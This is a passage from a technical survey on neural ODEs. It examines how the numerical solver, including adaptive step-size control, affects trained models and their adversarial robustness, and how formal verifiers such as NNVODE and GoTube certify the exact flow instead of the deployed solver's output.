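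The theorems need fairly strong assumptions. Both vector fields must be analytic (represented by a power series near each point) and bounded on a region that extends into the complex numbers, and T must be small enough. An example by Zhu and colleagues shows what can go wrong if the learned field can be arbitrarily large. Two Euler steps multiply the state by (1 + ah)², so a and −2/h − a give the same output. In the decay example with h = 1/2, the second solution is a = −3.213. Its two Euler steps take the input 1 to −0.607 and then to 0.368, which fits the data perfectly, but its exact flow gives 0.040. Training on final outputs alone does not rule this solution out, though a measurement at t = 1/2 would.

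The theory also assumes that some true differential equation generated the data. This makes sense for a pendulum but not for photographs and their labels, so the theory does not predict the critical step sizes on MNIST or CIFAR-10. It does not cover solvers that adapt their step sizes either.

### Convergence tests for learned dynamics

When a neural ODE models a physical system, users often want to run it at a different time resolution from the training data. They can check whether this works with a convergence test, running the trained model with smaller and smaller steps and comparing the results with the true trajectories. If the learned vector field f is close to the true one, the error falls at the rate expected of the solver and then levels off, because the error in f remains. If f has adapted to its training solver, the error is smallest at the training step size and grows as the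 steps get smaller.

Zhu and colleagues credit Krishnapriyan and colleagues with a convergence test for choosing a training solver that produces a meaningful continuous model. Queiruga and colleagues had earlier recommended training with high-order solvers, after seeing the same loss of performance that Ott and colleagues saw.

Farenga and Manzoni (2026), in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, ran such comparisons on a rotating rigid body, an oscillator, and a particle oscillating within potential wells. They trained some models in the usual way, by solving the learned equation with Euler's method and comparing the result with the data. These models were accurate only with Euler's method at the training step size. With smaller steps, the error rose and then levelled off well above its minimum. Second- and fourth-order solvers did not improve accuracy at any step size.

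Farenga and Manzoni's alternative, velocity matching, trains f without a solver. It joins consecutive observations with straight lines, picks random points on the lines, and trains f to match the line's slope at each point. In the decay example with observations half a time unit apart, this gives a = −0.960, much closer to the true value of −1 than the −0.787 from Euler training. With observations 0.1 apart, it gives −0.998. The error is roughly proportional to the square of the spacing, which matches the second-order accuracy they prove for the method.

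In the experiments, models trained this way passed the convergence test with all three solvers. At large steps, their error matched the true equation's error under the same solver, and at small steps it levelled off at the same value for all three solvers.

Farenga and Manzoni also prove that such a network exists. For any sufficiently smooth true vector field, bounded set of starting states and desired accuracy ε, there are a network f and a threshold step size such that a Runge–Kutta solver, run on f with any fixed step size below the threshold, stays within ε of the true trajectory at every step. The network needs a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU.

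The theorem does not imply that training will find such a network. It also gives no value for the threshold, which depends on the network and on ε. A user can run a convergence test on a trained model, but can't cite the theorem as proof that the model will pass.

### Learned equations with the wrong behaviour

A wrongly learned vector field can have the wrong long-term behaviour as well as the wrong values. Suppose the true system is dx/dt = −20x, and the model dx/dt = ax is trained using Euler's method with steps of 0.2. The numerical solution stays bounded only if a lies between −10 and 0, so training can't recover −20 however much data it has. With perfect data, training gives a = −4.9. Farenga and Manzoni prove a version of this limit for nonlinear systems with a stable resting point. If the total error of an Euler-trained model stays finite over ever longer runs, the learned field must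 satisfy the solver's stability condition at that point, whether or not the true field does.

The limit can make a learned system look more stable than the real one. Farenga and Manzoni show this on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos in which trajectories circle two unstable points without settling at either. As the training steps got larger, Euler-trained models learned a field in which one of these points attracts nearby trajectories, and trajectories collapsed onto it. Velocity matching kept the point from attracting trajectories and reproduced the chaotic motion. A proof that the Euler-trained model's flow settles into a safe region could therefore be correct even though the real system never settles.

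The training solver also affects whether the learned equation conserves quantities such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum. Zhu and colleagues show that it can do so only if the solver is symplectic, which no explicit Runge–Kutta method is. In Farenga and Manzoni's rigid-body experiment, the models trained with the Euler method gradually lost energy, and their trajectories left the sphere on which the true trajectories lie.

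### Models that hardly change

Other trained models still perform well with a different solver. Onken and Ruthotto trained continuous normalizing flows on five datasets using the classical fourth-order method with fixed steps, then evaluated them with an accurate adaptive solver. On MINIBOONE, a particle physics dataset, the test loss went from 10.45 to 10.50, where lower is better. On two other datasets it stayed the same to two decimal places. It changed more on POWER, a dataset of household electricity use, from −0.33 to −0.25, and the adaptive solver needed 2,066 evaluations of f, compared with 200 for the fixed-step solver.

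Testing the MINIBOONE model with a step size of h = 1, instead of the 0.25 used in training, improved the loss to 8.92, but mapping a point forward and then back missed the starting point by 0.28 on average. This error was 0.0015 at the training step size and less than a millionth at h = 0.05. The better loss was an artefact of the coarse solver. A model trained with the adaptive solver showed the same false improvement, so even a model that is faithful to its equation can get a misleading loss if the test solver is too coarse.

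In *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 500 and 2,000 units with Euler's method, the classical fourth-order method and Dormand–Prince. Training and test losses fell nearly identically with all three solvers, but Dormand–Prince, the adaptive method, took much longer on wide networks.

This result is limited evidence of solver independence, because Gao and colleagues compared separately trained models and did not swap solvers after training. The coarse models of Ott and colleagues were also as accurate as the fine ones until the solver changed. There is still reason to expect small numerical errors in Gao and colleagues' models. They scale the weights so that f stays moderate as the network gets wider, and they prove that the weights of very wide networks stay near their random starting values during training. They describe their system as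 relatively simple and warn that the result may not hold for harder equations, such as those that combine very fast and very slow changes.

Together, the experiments suggest that a model depends on its solver when the training solver's error on the learned field is large compared with the precision the task needs. Smaller steps and higher-order methods reduce the error. The precision needed varies greatly between tasks. A classifier gives the same label as long as the final state moves by less than its distance from the nearest class boundary, so moderate errors often don't change the label. A model of a physical system outputs the state itself, so any error in the state is an error in the output. Dependence is also more likely when no flow can fit the data, as with the spheres, because training then benefits from solver steps that no flow could reproduce.

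### Proofs about the flow of a solver-dependent model

If a model depends on its solver, a proof about its flow concerns a function that training never fitted to the data. For example, suppose the decay model trained with two Euler steps receives inputs from 1 to 1.05, and an output is safe if it is at least 0.4. The learned flow's outputs lie between 0.455 and 0.478, so a verifier can correctly prove the flow safe. But the outputs of both the training solver and the true system lie between 0.368 and 0.386, so all of them are unsafe.

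The proof can also fail when the model is fine. If outputs are instead safe when they are at most 0.4, the solver and the true system give safe outputs for all these inputs, but the learned flow gives unsafe outputs for all of them.

Running the model with a finer solver brings the program closer to the exact flow used in the proof, but loses the accuracy gained in training. The two-step model would need retraining with smaller steps before its flow was worth certifying. Without retraining, the proof should be about the solver map with the original step size, since that is the function that fits the data.

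A successful swap test makes a proof about the exact flow more relevant, but it does not extend the proof to the solver. The test compares accuracy on a sample of inputs, whereas a certificate covers every input in a set. Two solvers can have the same accuracy and mislabel different images. According to Ott and colleagues, two solvers give an input the same label if their final states differ by less than the change that the classifier can tolerate. A proof that uses this condition needs a guaranteed bound on the difference for every input in the set.

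## What does an adaptive solver compute when its steps depend on the input?

An adaptive solver chooses its steps based on the input, so it can apply different formulas to two nearly equal inputs. The solver map Ψ can therefore be discontinuous, while the flow φ is always continuous.

### One adaptive step

An adaptive solver computes each step with two methods of different order and uses the difference between the results to estimate the error. The simplest pair is Euler's method and improved Euler, also called Heun's method. If k₁ and k₂ are the values of f at the beginning and end of an Euler step of size h, the two results differ by (h/2)|k₁ − k₂|. The Dormand–Prince method compares a fourth-order result with a fifth-order one.

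The solver then compares the difference with the limit, which is the absolute tolerance plus the relative tolerance times the size of the state. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formulas. Each component of the state has its own limit, and the component's size is the larger of its magnitudes before and after the step. The solver divides each component's difference by its limit and takes the root mean square of these ratios, called err. If err is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it discards the result and tries again from the same state with a smaller step.

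In both cases err determines the next step size:

next h = 0.9 · h · (1/err)^(1/(q+1)),

where q is the lower of the two orders. The lower-order method's local error is roughly proportional to h^(q+1), so without the 0.9 the formula would give the step size at which err should be exactly 1. The 0.9 is a safety factor that makes the next step likely to pass. For Dormand–Prince, q is 4, so an err of 32 calls for half the step size, and the safety factor reduces this to 0.45 times the old one. By default, the step size can grow by at most a factor of 10 and shrink by at most a factor of 5 at a time.

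The first step has no earlier err to calculate its size from, so solvers commonly derive the size from x(0) and f(x(0)), which makes it depend on the input too. If the last step would go past T, the solver shortens it to end exactly at T.

These rules let step sizes vary continuously with the input, so even a small set of inputs can produce infinitely many step sequences. Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023) write in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* that verifiers for standard networks cannot handle this, so the team designed a restricted adaptive solver, which a later section covers.

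### What the tolerances limit

The relative tolerance matters most for large components and the absolute tolerance for small ones. With a relative tolerance of 10⁻³ and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the error limit is about 0.1 for a component of size 100 and 10⁻⁶ for a component at zero. If the absolute tolerance were zero, the limit would also be zero whenever the component was. Certara's solver documentation page *RTOL — ATOL — MAXSTEP ODE error controls* warns that setting the absolute tolerance to zero can cause errors and rules it out for one family of solvers.

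Because err is an average, a single component can exceed its limit. In a state with 100 components, err is still 1 when one component has a difference ten times its limit and the other 99 have none. Neural ODEs for images often have thousands of components, so a single component can exceed its limit by even more.

As MathWorks' *Understanding Tolerances in Ordinary Differential Equation Solvers* (2024) explains, the exact solution is usually unknown, so the solver can control only an estimate of the error. To get this estimate, solvers often compute a lower-order and a higher-order result at each step. The difference between them approximates the error of the lower-order result, but many solvers continue from the higher-order one. Lecture notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, call this local extrapolation and list MATLAB's ode23 and ode45 as solvers that use it. The higher-order result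 is usually more accurate than the estimate suggests, but this isn't guaranteed.

### A jump in the solver map

Suppose an adaptive solver uses the Euler–Heun pair on dx/dt = −x up to T = 0.5. It first tries a step of 0.5 and keeps Heun's result if it differs from Euler's by at most 0.1. Otherwise, it halves the step size and tries again.

For a positive input x, the difference between the two results is h²x/2, which is 0.125x for the first step. If x is at most 0.8, the solver therefore accepts this step and outputs 0.625x. For slightly larger inputs, it takes two steps of 0.25, each of which multiplies the state by 0.78125, so the output is about 0.6104x. The flow multiplies every input by about 0.6065.

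| Input | Steps | Solver output | Flow output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | one | 0.4938 | 0.4792 |
| 0.80 | one | 0.5000 | 0.4852 |
| just above 0.80 | two | 0.4883 | 0.4852 |
| 0.81 | two | 0.4944 | 0.4913 |
| 0.82 | two | 0.5005 | 0.4974 |

If an output is safe when it is at most 0.49, the flow is safe at the input 0.8 but the solver is not. An input just above 0.8 is safe under both.

The solver also fails to preserve order, because 0.80 has a larger output than 0.81. It isn't one-to-one either, since 0.80 and about 0.8192 both map to 0.5. Both problems come from the switch between one Heun step of 0.5 and two of 0.25. A fixed-step solver would have neither problem here, because each of these step sizes preserves order when used for every input.

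Halving makes the jump easy to calculate, but the standard step-size update also causes one. Just above 0.8, err is barely more than 1, so the solver retries with a step of 0.45 and finishes with a shortened step of 0.05. The output is 0.4956 instead of 0.5000. The safety factor causes this jump because it makes the second attempt at least 10% shorter than the first. Shortening the last step does not cause jumps by itself, since a step's effect goes to zero with its length.

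A tighter tolerance makes the jumps smaller but can add more. With halving and a tolerance of 0.01, the solver map has two jumps for inputs between 0 and 1, at 0.08 and 0.32. Each is about 0.001 high, compared with 0.012 for the original jump.

### Proofs that assume a continuous model

A proof valid for the flow can fail for a solver map with jumps. For example, a flow with one state variable preserves order, so its largest output on an interval comes from the largest input, and a verifier only has to check the ends of the interval. Suppose the verifier also checks only the ends for the adaptive solver above, with inputs from 0.7 to 0.802. The outputs there are 0.4375 and 0.4895, both safe, but all inputs from just above 0.784 up to 0.8 give unsafe outputs.

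Lipschitz bounds have a similar problem. Each of the solver's two formulas has a slope of at most 0.625. The input 0.801 has the output 0.4889, so if the whole map had a Lipschitz constant of 0.625, every input within 0.0015 of 0.801 would have an output below 0.4899. But the input 0.8 is 0.001 away and has the output 0.5. No finite Lipschitz constant holds across the jump, because inputs on either side can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay 0.012 apart.

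These methods still work on a set of inputs that all lead to the same decisions. For inputs from 0.7 to 0.79, this solver always takes one step, so its map is multiplication by 0.625. The proof must first show that no input in the set leads to a different decision. If some inputs do, the proof must cover every possible sequence of steps.

With more state variables, the inputs where err equals 1 typically form a surface, and the solver's output can jump when the input crosses it. Each attempted step can add another such surface, so an input on which the solver attempts ten steps may lie close to several of them.

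### Why a tolerance doesn't bound the final error

The tolerance applies to one step at a time, and the equation can magnify the error of an early step. For dx/dt = 5x up to T = 1, every step may pass the test while the final error is more than 100 times the tolerance.

The estimate can also miss an error completely. Consider the vector field f(x) = min(1, 4|x − 0.5|), which a ReLU network with three hidden units can compute. The field equals 1 except between 0.25 and 0.75, where it dips to zero at x = 0.5. The true solution from 0 slows down in the dip and reaches 0.488 at T = 1. It can never pass 0.5, because 0.5 is a fixed point.

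If the Euler–Heun solver tries a first step of 1, it evaluates f only at 0 and 1. Both values are 1, so Euler and Heun both give 1 and the estimated error is zero. The solver accepts this step at any tolerance, although the result is wrong by 0.512. If outputs up to 0.6 are safe, the flow's output is safe but the solver's is not. Dormand–Prince evaluates f at more points within the step, so causing the same failure would take a more contrived vector field.

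Shampine (2004), in *Error Estimation and Control for ODEs*, is accordingly modest about error control, saying it "inspires some confidence in the numerical solution". Some programs also estimate the global error. The methods that Shampine and Watts (1976) consider all require two integrations, for example with the same program at two different tolerances. The difference between the two results gives an error estimate for that one input, but a certificate needs a bound that holds for every input in the set.

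### When smaller tolerances reduce the error

Ideally, the global error would shrink in proportion to the tolerance, a property called tolerance proportionality. Calvo, Higham and colleagues show in *Stepsize selection for tolerance proportionality in explicit Runge-Kutta codes* that this can fail if the leading term of the error estimate passes through zero. Near such a point the estimate is too small, so the solver takes steps that are too long. Some methods are not sensitive to this. The paper also proposes a new step-size rule that makes the error behave more reliably with negligible extra computation.

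Lamba and Stuart (1998), in *Convergence results for the MATLAB ODE23 routine*, prove that a class of adaptive solvers, including ode23 from MATLAB 4.2, converges to the true solution as the tolerance τ goes to zero. The constants in their error bounds stay bounded near fixed points, unlike those in earlier theories.

A review of their paper, listed as *Convergence results for the MATLAB ode23 routine* (1999), gives more detail. The global error is at most

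C τ^γ,

where γ is positive and C depends on the end time T and on the bounded set that contains the initial states. The equation must be sufficiently smooth, and the solution must stay away from points where the leading term of the local error, divided by the size of f, vanishes.

The dip example shows why such a condition matters. For the Euler–Heun pair, the leading term of the estimate is (h²/2) f′(x) f(x). This term is zero at the starting point because f is flat there, so the solver does not detect the dip ahead. Smoothing the corners of the dip would not change this as long as f stays flat at the starting point.

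The theorem also depends on details of the program, so it can't be assumed to hold for another adaptive solver, even one with the same name. MATLAB 5.0 introduced a new version of ode23 with a different pair of methods and a more sophisticated step-size rule. The theory does not cover this version, and Lamba and Stuart give a two-variable linear system on which the new version converges very poorly.

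Even where these theorems apply, they are hard to use in a certificate. They describe what happens as the tolerance goes to zero, but a deployed model runs at a fixed tolerance such as 10⁻³. To bound the error at that tolerance, a verifier would need a numerical value for C and proof that the tolerance is small enough for the bound to hold.

### Does error control remove false fixed points?

Error control removes many of the false fixed points that fixed-step Runge–Kutta methods can have. For example, improved Euler with h = 1 stays at x = 1.915 when solving dx/dt = −4 tanh(x). The slopes k₁ and k₂ are opposite there, which gives an Euler–Heun pair an estimated error of 3.83, so the solver rejects the step at any reasonable tolerance.

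More generally, Heun's result leaves a state unchanged only if k₂ = −k₁. If f has Lipschitz constant L, this requires hL to be at least 2. The estimated error at such a point is h|f(x)|, which must be no more than the tolerance. Together, the two conditions give

|f(x)| ≤ tolerance × L/2.

In the tanh example, L is 4, so with an absolute tolerance of 0.01, f can be at most 0.02 at any remaining false fixed point. All such points lie within about 0.005 of the true fixed point at zero.

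*Does Error Control Suppress Spuriosity?* (Aves, Griffiths and Higham, 1997) studies adaptive methods as a class and finds that error control generally removes false fixed points for systems of several equations. With a single equation, these points can remain, but the way the solver chooses its steps usually makes them unstable, so numerical solutions move away from them. In exceptional cases, a false fixed point attracts solutions even at arbitrarily small tolerances.

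*Phase space error control for dynamical systems* proposes an extra test that prevents both false fixed points and false cycles of two values. The error of each step must be less than a fixed fraction of the distance the solution travels during the step. This rules out the false fixed points of the Euler–Heun pair, where the estimated error h|f(x)| is as large as the Euler step. The test adds very little computation, and some nonzero step size always satisfies it.

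### Attacks on adaptive solvers

Adaptive steps also affect attempts to find unsafe inputs. An adversarial attack on an image classifier looks for a small change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. Early work suggested that neural ODEs resist such attacks unusually well. Carrara, Falchi and Amato (2019), in *On the robustness to adversarial examples of neural ODE image classifiers*, found them more robust than residual networks. Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, reported 59.15% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images for a neural ODE and 0% for a residual network. They attributed part of this robustness to the solver's adaptive steps.

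Huang and colleagues first reached a similar result and then found evidence against it. They designed a neural ODE block whose weights, according to their theorem, make the flow stable, so that small enough input changes have only small effects however large T is. The theorem assumes a small positive damping term, which they set to zero in the experiments. It also gives no bound on how small an input change must be, so it can't certify any particular image.

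They tested one network made entirely of these blocks (SONet) and one with such a block only in its first layer (SOBlock). For comparison, they used a residual network trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Each pixel could change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the larger version of each network.

| Network | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA |
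|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

PGD (projected gradient descent) repeatedly changes the image in the direction that, according to the gradient, most increases the classifier's loss. SPSA estimates a good direction from the model's outputs, without using gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients of a different objective, which compares the class scores directly. The neural ODEs looked more robust than the adversarially trained network under the short PGD attack and much less robust under the other two.

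Huang and colleagues conclude that the adaptive solver masks the gradients, so PGD fails to find adversarial images that exist. To test this, they trained versions of SOBlock with different solvers. Accuracy under PGD was 0% with Euler's method and with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, both using a single step of size 1. It was 71.20% with Dormand–Prince at a tolerance of 0.1 and 63.87% at 0.001. For ordinary neural ODEs, it was also 0% with both fixed-step methods, and 42.69% with Dormand–Prince at a tolerance of 0.1.

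They also recorded the solver's steps during an attack. At a tolerance of 0.1, the first step shrank from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 iterations. At a tolerance of 0.001, the number of steps rose from three to four.

The jump example shows one way gradients can steer an attack away from unsafe inputs. Suppose the attacker can choose any input from 0.799 to 0.802 and starts at 0.801, looking for an output above 0.49. The slope there is positive, so the attack moves up to 0.802 and stops at a safe output of 0.4895. The unsafe inputs are at 0.8 and below, and trying a few random inputs would find them. Huang and colleagues did not test whether jumps like this caused PGD to fail in their experiments.

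Their solver comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of adaptivity, because the fixed-step models took just one step, while Dormand–Prince took two or more and used a more accurate method. A fixed-step solver with many small steps would have shown more clearly whether adaptivity was responsible. The Carlini–Wagner and SPSA results do not depend on this comparison and are enough to show that the high PGD scores were misleading.

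### The reply about integration time

Chu, Wei and colleagues (2022) disagree with this explanation in *Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation* and attribute the robustness to the integration time T instead. Their neural ODEs with T = 1 also used Dormand–Prince but were less robust than residual networks under gradient attacks. If adaptive steps were enough to defeat such attacks, these models should have done better.

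Longer integration times improved robustness. With an integration time of T = 500, a neural ODE classified 69.94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy under PGD attack was 25.07% when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 and 20.24% when the limit was 20/255.

The reply shows that an adaptive solver does not always protect a model against PGD, but it doesn't rule out masked gradients. Chu and colleagues used only PGD and a variant with momentum, both of which follow gradients. By their formula, the attacks took between 10 and 24 steps at these two limits, compared with up to 1,000 for Huang and colleagues. A longer integration time also gives an adaptive solver more steps to choose, which could make the gradients less reliable. Running SPSA or a similar attack on the T = 500 model would help separate the two explanations.

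### Changing the tolerance after training

If an attack depends on the solver's exact steps, changing the tolerance might defeat it. Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization*, using models trained with Dormand–Prince at a tolerance of 10⁻³. At test time, they ran each image with 20 randomly chosen tolerances between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹ and flagged it as adversarial if too few of the runs agreed on a label. On CIFAR-10, requiring all 20 to agree kept about 92% of the original images and let through 15% of the adversarial ones.

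The attacker in this test didn't know about the defence. A follow-up, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers* (Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues, 2022), let the attacker choose a tolerance too. When the attacker and the classifier used the same tolerance, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image at every tolerance tested. Looser tolerances forced it to make larger changes, which averaged 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 13.7 × 10⁻⁵ at a tolerance of 1. On MNIST, the success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.7% over the same range.

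Many successful attacks failed when the classifier ran at a different tolerance from the one used to make them. On CIFAR-10, 66.2% of the adversarial images made at a tolerance of 10⁻³ failed against the same model running at a tolerance of 1. On MNIST, the largest failure rate was 78.3%, for images made at 1 and tested at 10⁻³. An attacker who knows the classifier's tolerance can avoid these failures by matching it. Carrara and colleagues expect that defeating random tolerances would take much more computation, but they did not test an attack designed to work across a range of tolerances.

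Loosening the tolerance from the tightest setting to the loosest raised the error on clean CIFAR-10 images only from 9.1% to 11.3%, but it changed the labels of many adversarial images. A certificate for one tolerance therefore can't be reused at another without further proof. If the program picks its tolerance at random, the certificate has to cover every tolerance it might pick.

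## How is the exact flow certified, and what does the proof leave out?

A verifier certifies the flow φ by computing sets that provably contain every true solution starting in the input set. Numerical analysts call this validated integration. The verifier moves forward in short time steps and proves an error bound for each. It doesn't need a formula for the solution or any knowledge of the deployed solver.

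### One validated step

At each step, the verifier first finds a box B that contains every solution for the whole duration of the step. It then uses B to bound the error of a Taylor expansion, which gives a tighter set that contains the solutions at the end of the step.

Take the equation dx/dt = −4 tanh(x) again, with inputs from 0.5 to 1.5. Suppose the verifier takes a step of 0.1 and tries the interval from 0 to 1.5 as B. The rate of change on B lies between −3.63 and 0, so a state that stays in B falls by at most 0.363 during the step and never rises. A state that starts between 0.5 and 1.5 therefore remains between 0.137 and 1.5, which is inside B.

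This check assumes what it is meant to prove, that the solution stays in B, but Picard's construction justifies the check without that assumption. The construction takes any continuous curve y(t) in B and builds a new curve that starts at x(0) and changes at the rate f(y(t)). The check shows that the new curve also stays in B. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that this operation leaves some curve in B unchanged. That curve solves the equation, and because the equation has only one solution, the solution stays in B. If the check fails, the verifier tries a larger box or a shorter step.

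For the second stage, Taylor's theorem gives

x(0.1) = x(0) + 0.1 f(x(0)) + 0.005 x″(s),

where s is an unknown time between 0 and 0.1. For this equation, x″ = 16 tanh(x)(1 − tanh²(x)). Although s is unknown, the state at time s lies in B, where x″ is between 0 and 6.16. The last term is therefore between 0 and 0.031. The first two terms take 0.5 to 0.315 and 1.5 to 1.138, so every solution lies between 0.315 and 1.169 at t = 0.1. The exact range is 0.343 to 1.154.

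A second step of the same kind shows that every solution lies between 0.19 and 0.88 at t = 0.2. The vector field points downwards at x = 1 and upwards at x = −1, so every solution stays between −1 and 1 after that. This proves that the flow's outputs at T = 10 are safe.

The step of 0.1 is used only in the proof and is unrelated to the step size of the deployed solver. The proof holds even though Euler's method with h = 1 gives unsafe outputs here. The first two Taylor terms are an Euler step, but the result applies to the exact flow because the third term has a proven bound. A different verifier step would give a different enclosure of the same flow.

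### Keeping the enclosure small

Boxes work well with one state variable but can grow quickly with two. Suppose a flow rotates the plane and the input set is a square with sides of length 1. After an eighth of a turn, the square is tilted 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of length 1.41. If the verifier replaces the set with such a box after every eighth of a turn, the sides are 16 times too long after one full turn, even though the flow has brought the square back to where it started. Shorter steps make this worse, and with 80 steps per turn the sides end up about 335 times too long.

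This growth is called the wrapping effect. Many verifiers limit it with Taylor models, which combine a polynomial in the starting state and time with an interval for the error. The polynomial preserves the link between each input and its output, which a box loses.

*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* works through a case with dx/dt = x², starting states z from 1 to 1.25, and times up to 1/8. The candidate enclosure is z + z²t, with an error between −1/8 and 1/8. Applying Picard's operation to any curve in this enclosure gives a curve whose error is between −3/64 and 21/256. This is within the allowed range, so the enclosure holds for every starting state and every time in the step.

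### NNVODE

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) introduced NNVODE in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. They describe it as the first deterministic verification framework for a general class of neural ODEs. This class includes models with several differential equations and ordinary layers before, between and after them. Earlier methods for neural ODEs gave guarantees that held only with a chosen probability.

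NNVODE passes a set through the layers one at a time. For nonlinear differential equations, it uses CORA, a reachability toolbox that represents sets as zonotopes (symmetric shapes built by adding line segments) or as curved versions of them. The vector field must use smooth activation functions such as tanh, but the ordinary layers may use ReLU.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define the reachable set of a differential-equation layer using the exact solution from each starting state, so they certify the flow. They use the usual definition of soundness, that the computed set contains the output of every input.

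They also explain soundness in terms of simulation, writing that if one simulates the model from any point in the input set, "the output point is always contained within the reachable output set". This does not follow from their definition of the reachable set, because a simulation computes the solver map Ψ, and a set that contains φ(x) need not contain Ψ(x). In the tanh example, a sound set for T = 10 can be smaller than 10⁻¹⁶, while Euler's method with h = 1 gives a value near 1.92.

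The result of a more accurate solver can also fall outside the set. In the example dx/dt = −x, the midpoint method with four steps gave 0.3725 at T = 1, while the exact value is 0.3679. An enclosure that extends 0.001 on either side of the exact value is sound but does not contain the midpoint result.

An enclosure's slack is often larger than the solver's error, so simulated outputs usually fall inside the enclosure. Plotting some of them over the computed set is a sensible way to look for bugs. But a better verifier may compute a tighter enclosure that excludes the same points.

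### How far NNVODE scales

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared NNVODE with Flow* and JuliaReach, two general reachability tools, and with GoTube, a statistical tool. The table gives computation times in seconds for the smallest input sets they tried. They set a two-hour limit and tried three to five parameter combinations per benchmark, so experts in the other tools might get better results.

| Neural ODE | End time T | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
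|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 | 4.0 | no result | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 | timed out | 106.4 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 | timed out | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Controlled cart-pole | 2 | timed out | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

Running time rises steeply with the number of state variables. On a damped oscillator, adding one state variable raised the time of NNVODE's fastest method from 34 to 146 seconds, and adding a second raised it to 441. The tool's other three methods did not finish within two hours with two added variables. In a separate test on randomly generated models, the nonlinear equations had between two and five state variables, and the slowest run took 1,226 seconds.

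Each of the six MNIST classifiers contained a single linear differential equation, whose flow is a fixed matrix multiplication plus a constant. These experiments therefore avoid the main difficulty of enclosing a nonlinear flow, although they look much larger. With every pixel allowed to change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, NNVODE proved between 86% and 100% of 50 sampled images robust, depending on the model. The average time per image ranged from 0.12 seconds for the smallest model to 1,736 seconds for the largest convolutional one.

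Verification was also much faster with linear equations in a control problem where a neural network keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. NNVODE proved safety for three models of the cars' motion, taking 0.86 seconds with a linear neural ODE, 14.9 seconds with the original equations and 998.7 seconds with a nonlinear neural ODE.

### Statistical guarantees and integration error

Statistical methods try to avoid the wrapping effect by following individual trajectories instead of sets. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) proposes one such method, called Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability. The method takes a ball of inputs and, at each chosen time, looks for the greatest distance between the trajectory from the ball's centre and any other trajectory starting in the ball. This distance determines the size of an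 ellipsoid that should contain all the states at that time.

The search covers only the surface of the input ball, because the flow maps the surface of the ball to the surface of its image. The method samples random points there and uses gradient descent to find larger distances. Around each point, a Lipschitz bound gives a region where no distance can exceed the largest one found so far by more than a chosen factor. The search stops when the probability that these regions include the point with the largest distance reaches a chosen level, such as 99%.

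Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022) implemented this method and found it too slow even for a simple model of a car. Their algorithm, *GoTube*, replaces the rigorous Lipschitz bound with a statistical estimate and processes many samples in parallel. On a cart-pole with a neural controller, it produced a tube up to 10 seconds at 95% confidence. The enclosures of four deterministic tools blew up before then.

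Both methods define their target as the exact solution but compute their trajectories with a numerical solver. Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability integrates the centre numerically and uses a standard solver routine to compute its gradients. GoTube integrates both the centre and the samples numerically. The theorems assume that these numerical results are exact. The stated probability accounts for the chance that sampling misses the worst point and, in GoTube, for the estimated Lipschitz constants, but not for the integration error.

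If every computed state is within ε of the true one, each measured distance can be wrong by up to 2ε, and the centre of the enclosing ball by up to another ε. With an accurate solver, these errors may be tiny compared with the ball. GoTube enlarges the greatest sampled distance by a factor, usually 1.1 in the experiments. The proof uses this margin to cover the points between samples, so it can't be counted again for the solver's errors, though it may be large enough to absorb them.

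If GoTube used a coarse solver, such as Euler's method with h = 1, on the tanh example, the centre and both endpoints would end up near 1.91. The ball would have a radius of less than 0.02 and contain none of the flow's outputs, which are all close to zero. More samples would not help, because they would all have the same solver error.

The guarantee is rigorous for the flow only if the sampled trajectories are computed with validated integration or have another proven error bound. It also may not hold for the solver. Searching only the surface of the input set is valid because the flow is invertible, but a coarse solver can fold the set so that an interior point ends up farthest from the centre. The Lipschitz argument also fails if an adaptive solver's output jumps as the input varies.

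### Safety between time steps

Some requirements apply at every moment of the motion, such as a robot avoiding an obstacle, and checking the position only at the solver's steps can miss a collision. Suppose a neural ODE moves a point counterclockwise around a circle at a constant speed of one turn per unit of time, starting at (1, 0), with an obstacle at (0, 1). The exact positions at t = 0, 1/2 and 1 are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). None of them is at the obstacle, but the point hits it at t = 1/4.

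Validated integration covers this case because the box from the first stage contains the solution throughout the step. If that box touches the obstacle, the verifier can shorten the step to get a tighter box. A basic solver map has no values between steps, so a proof about it can't cover those times unless the program also specifies how to interpolate.

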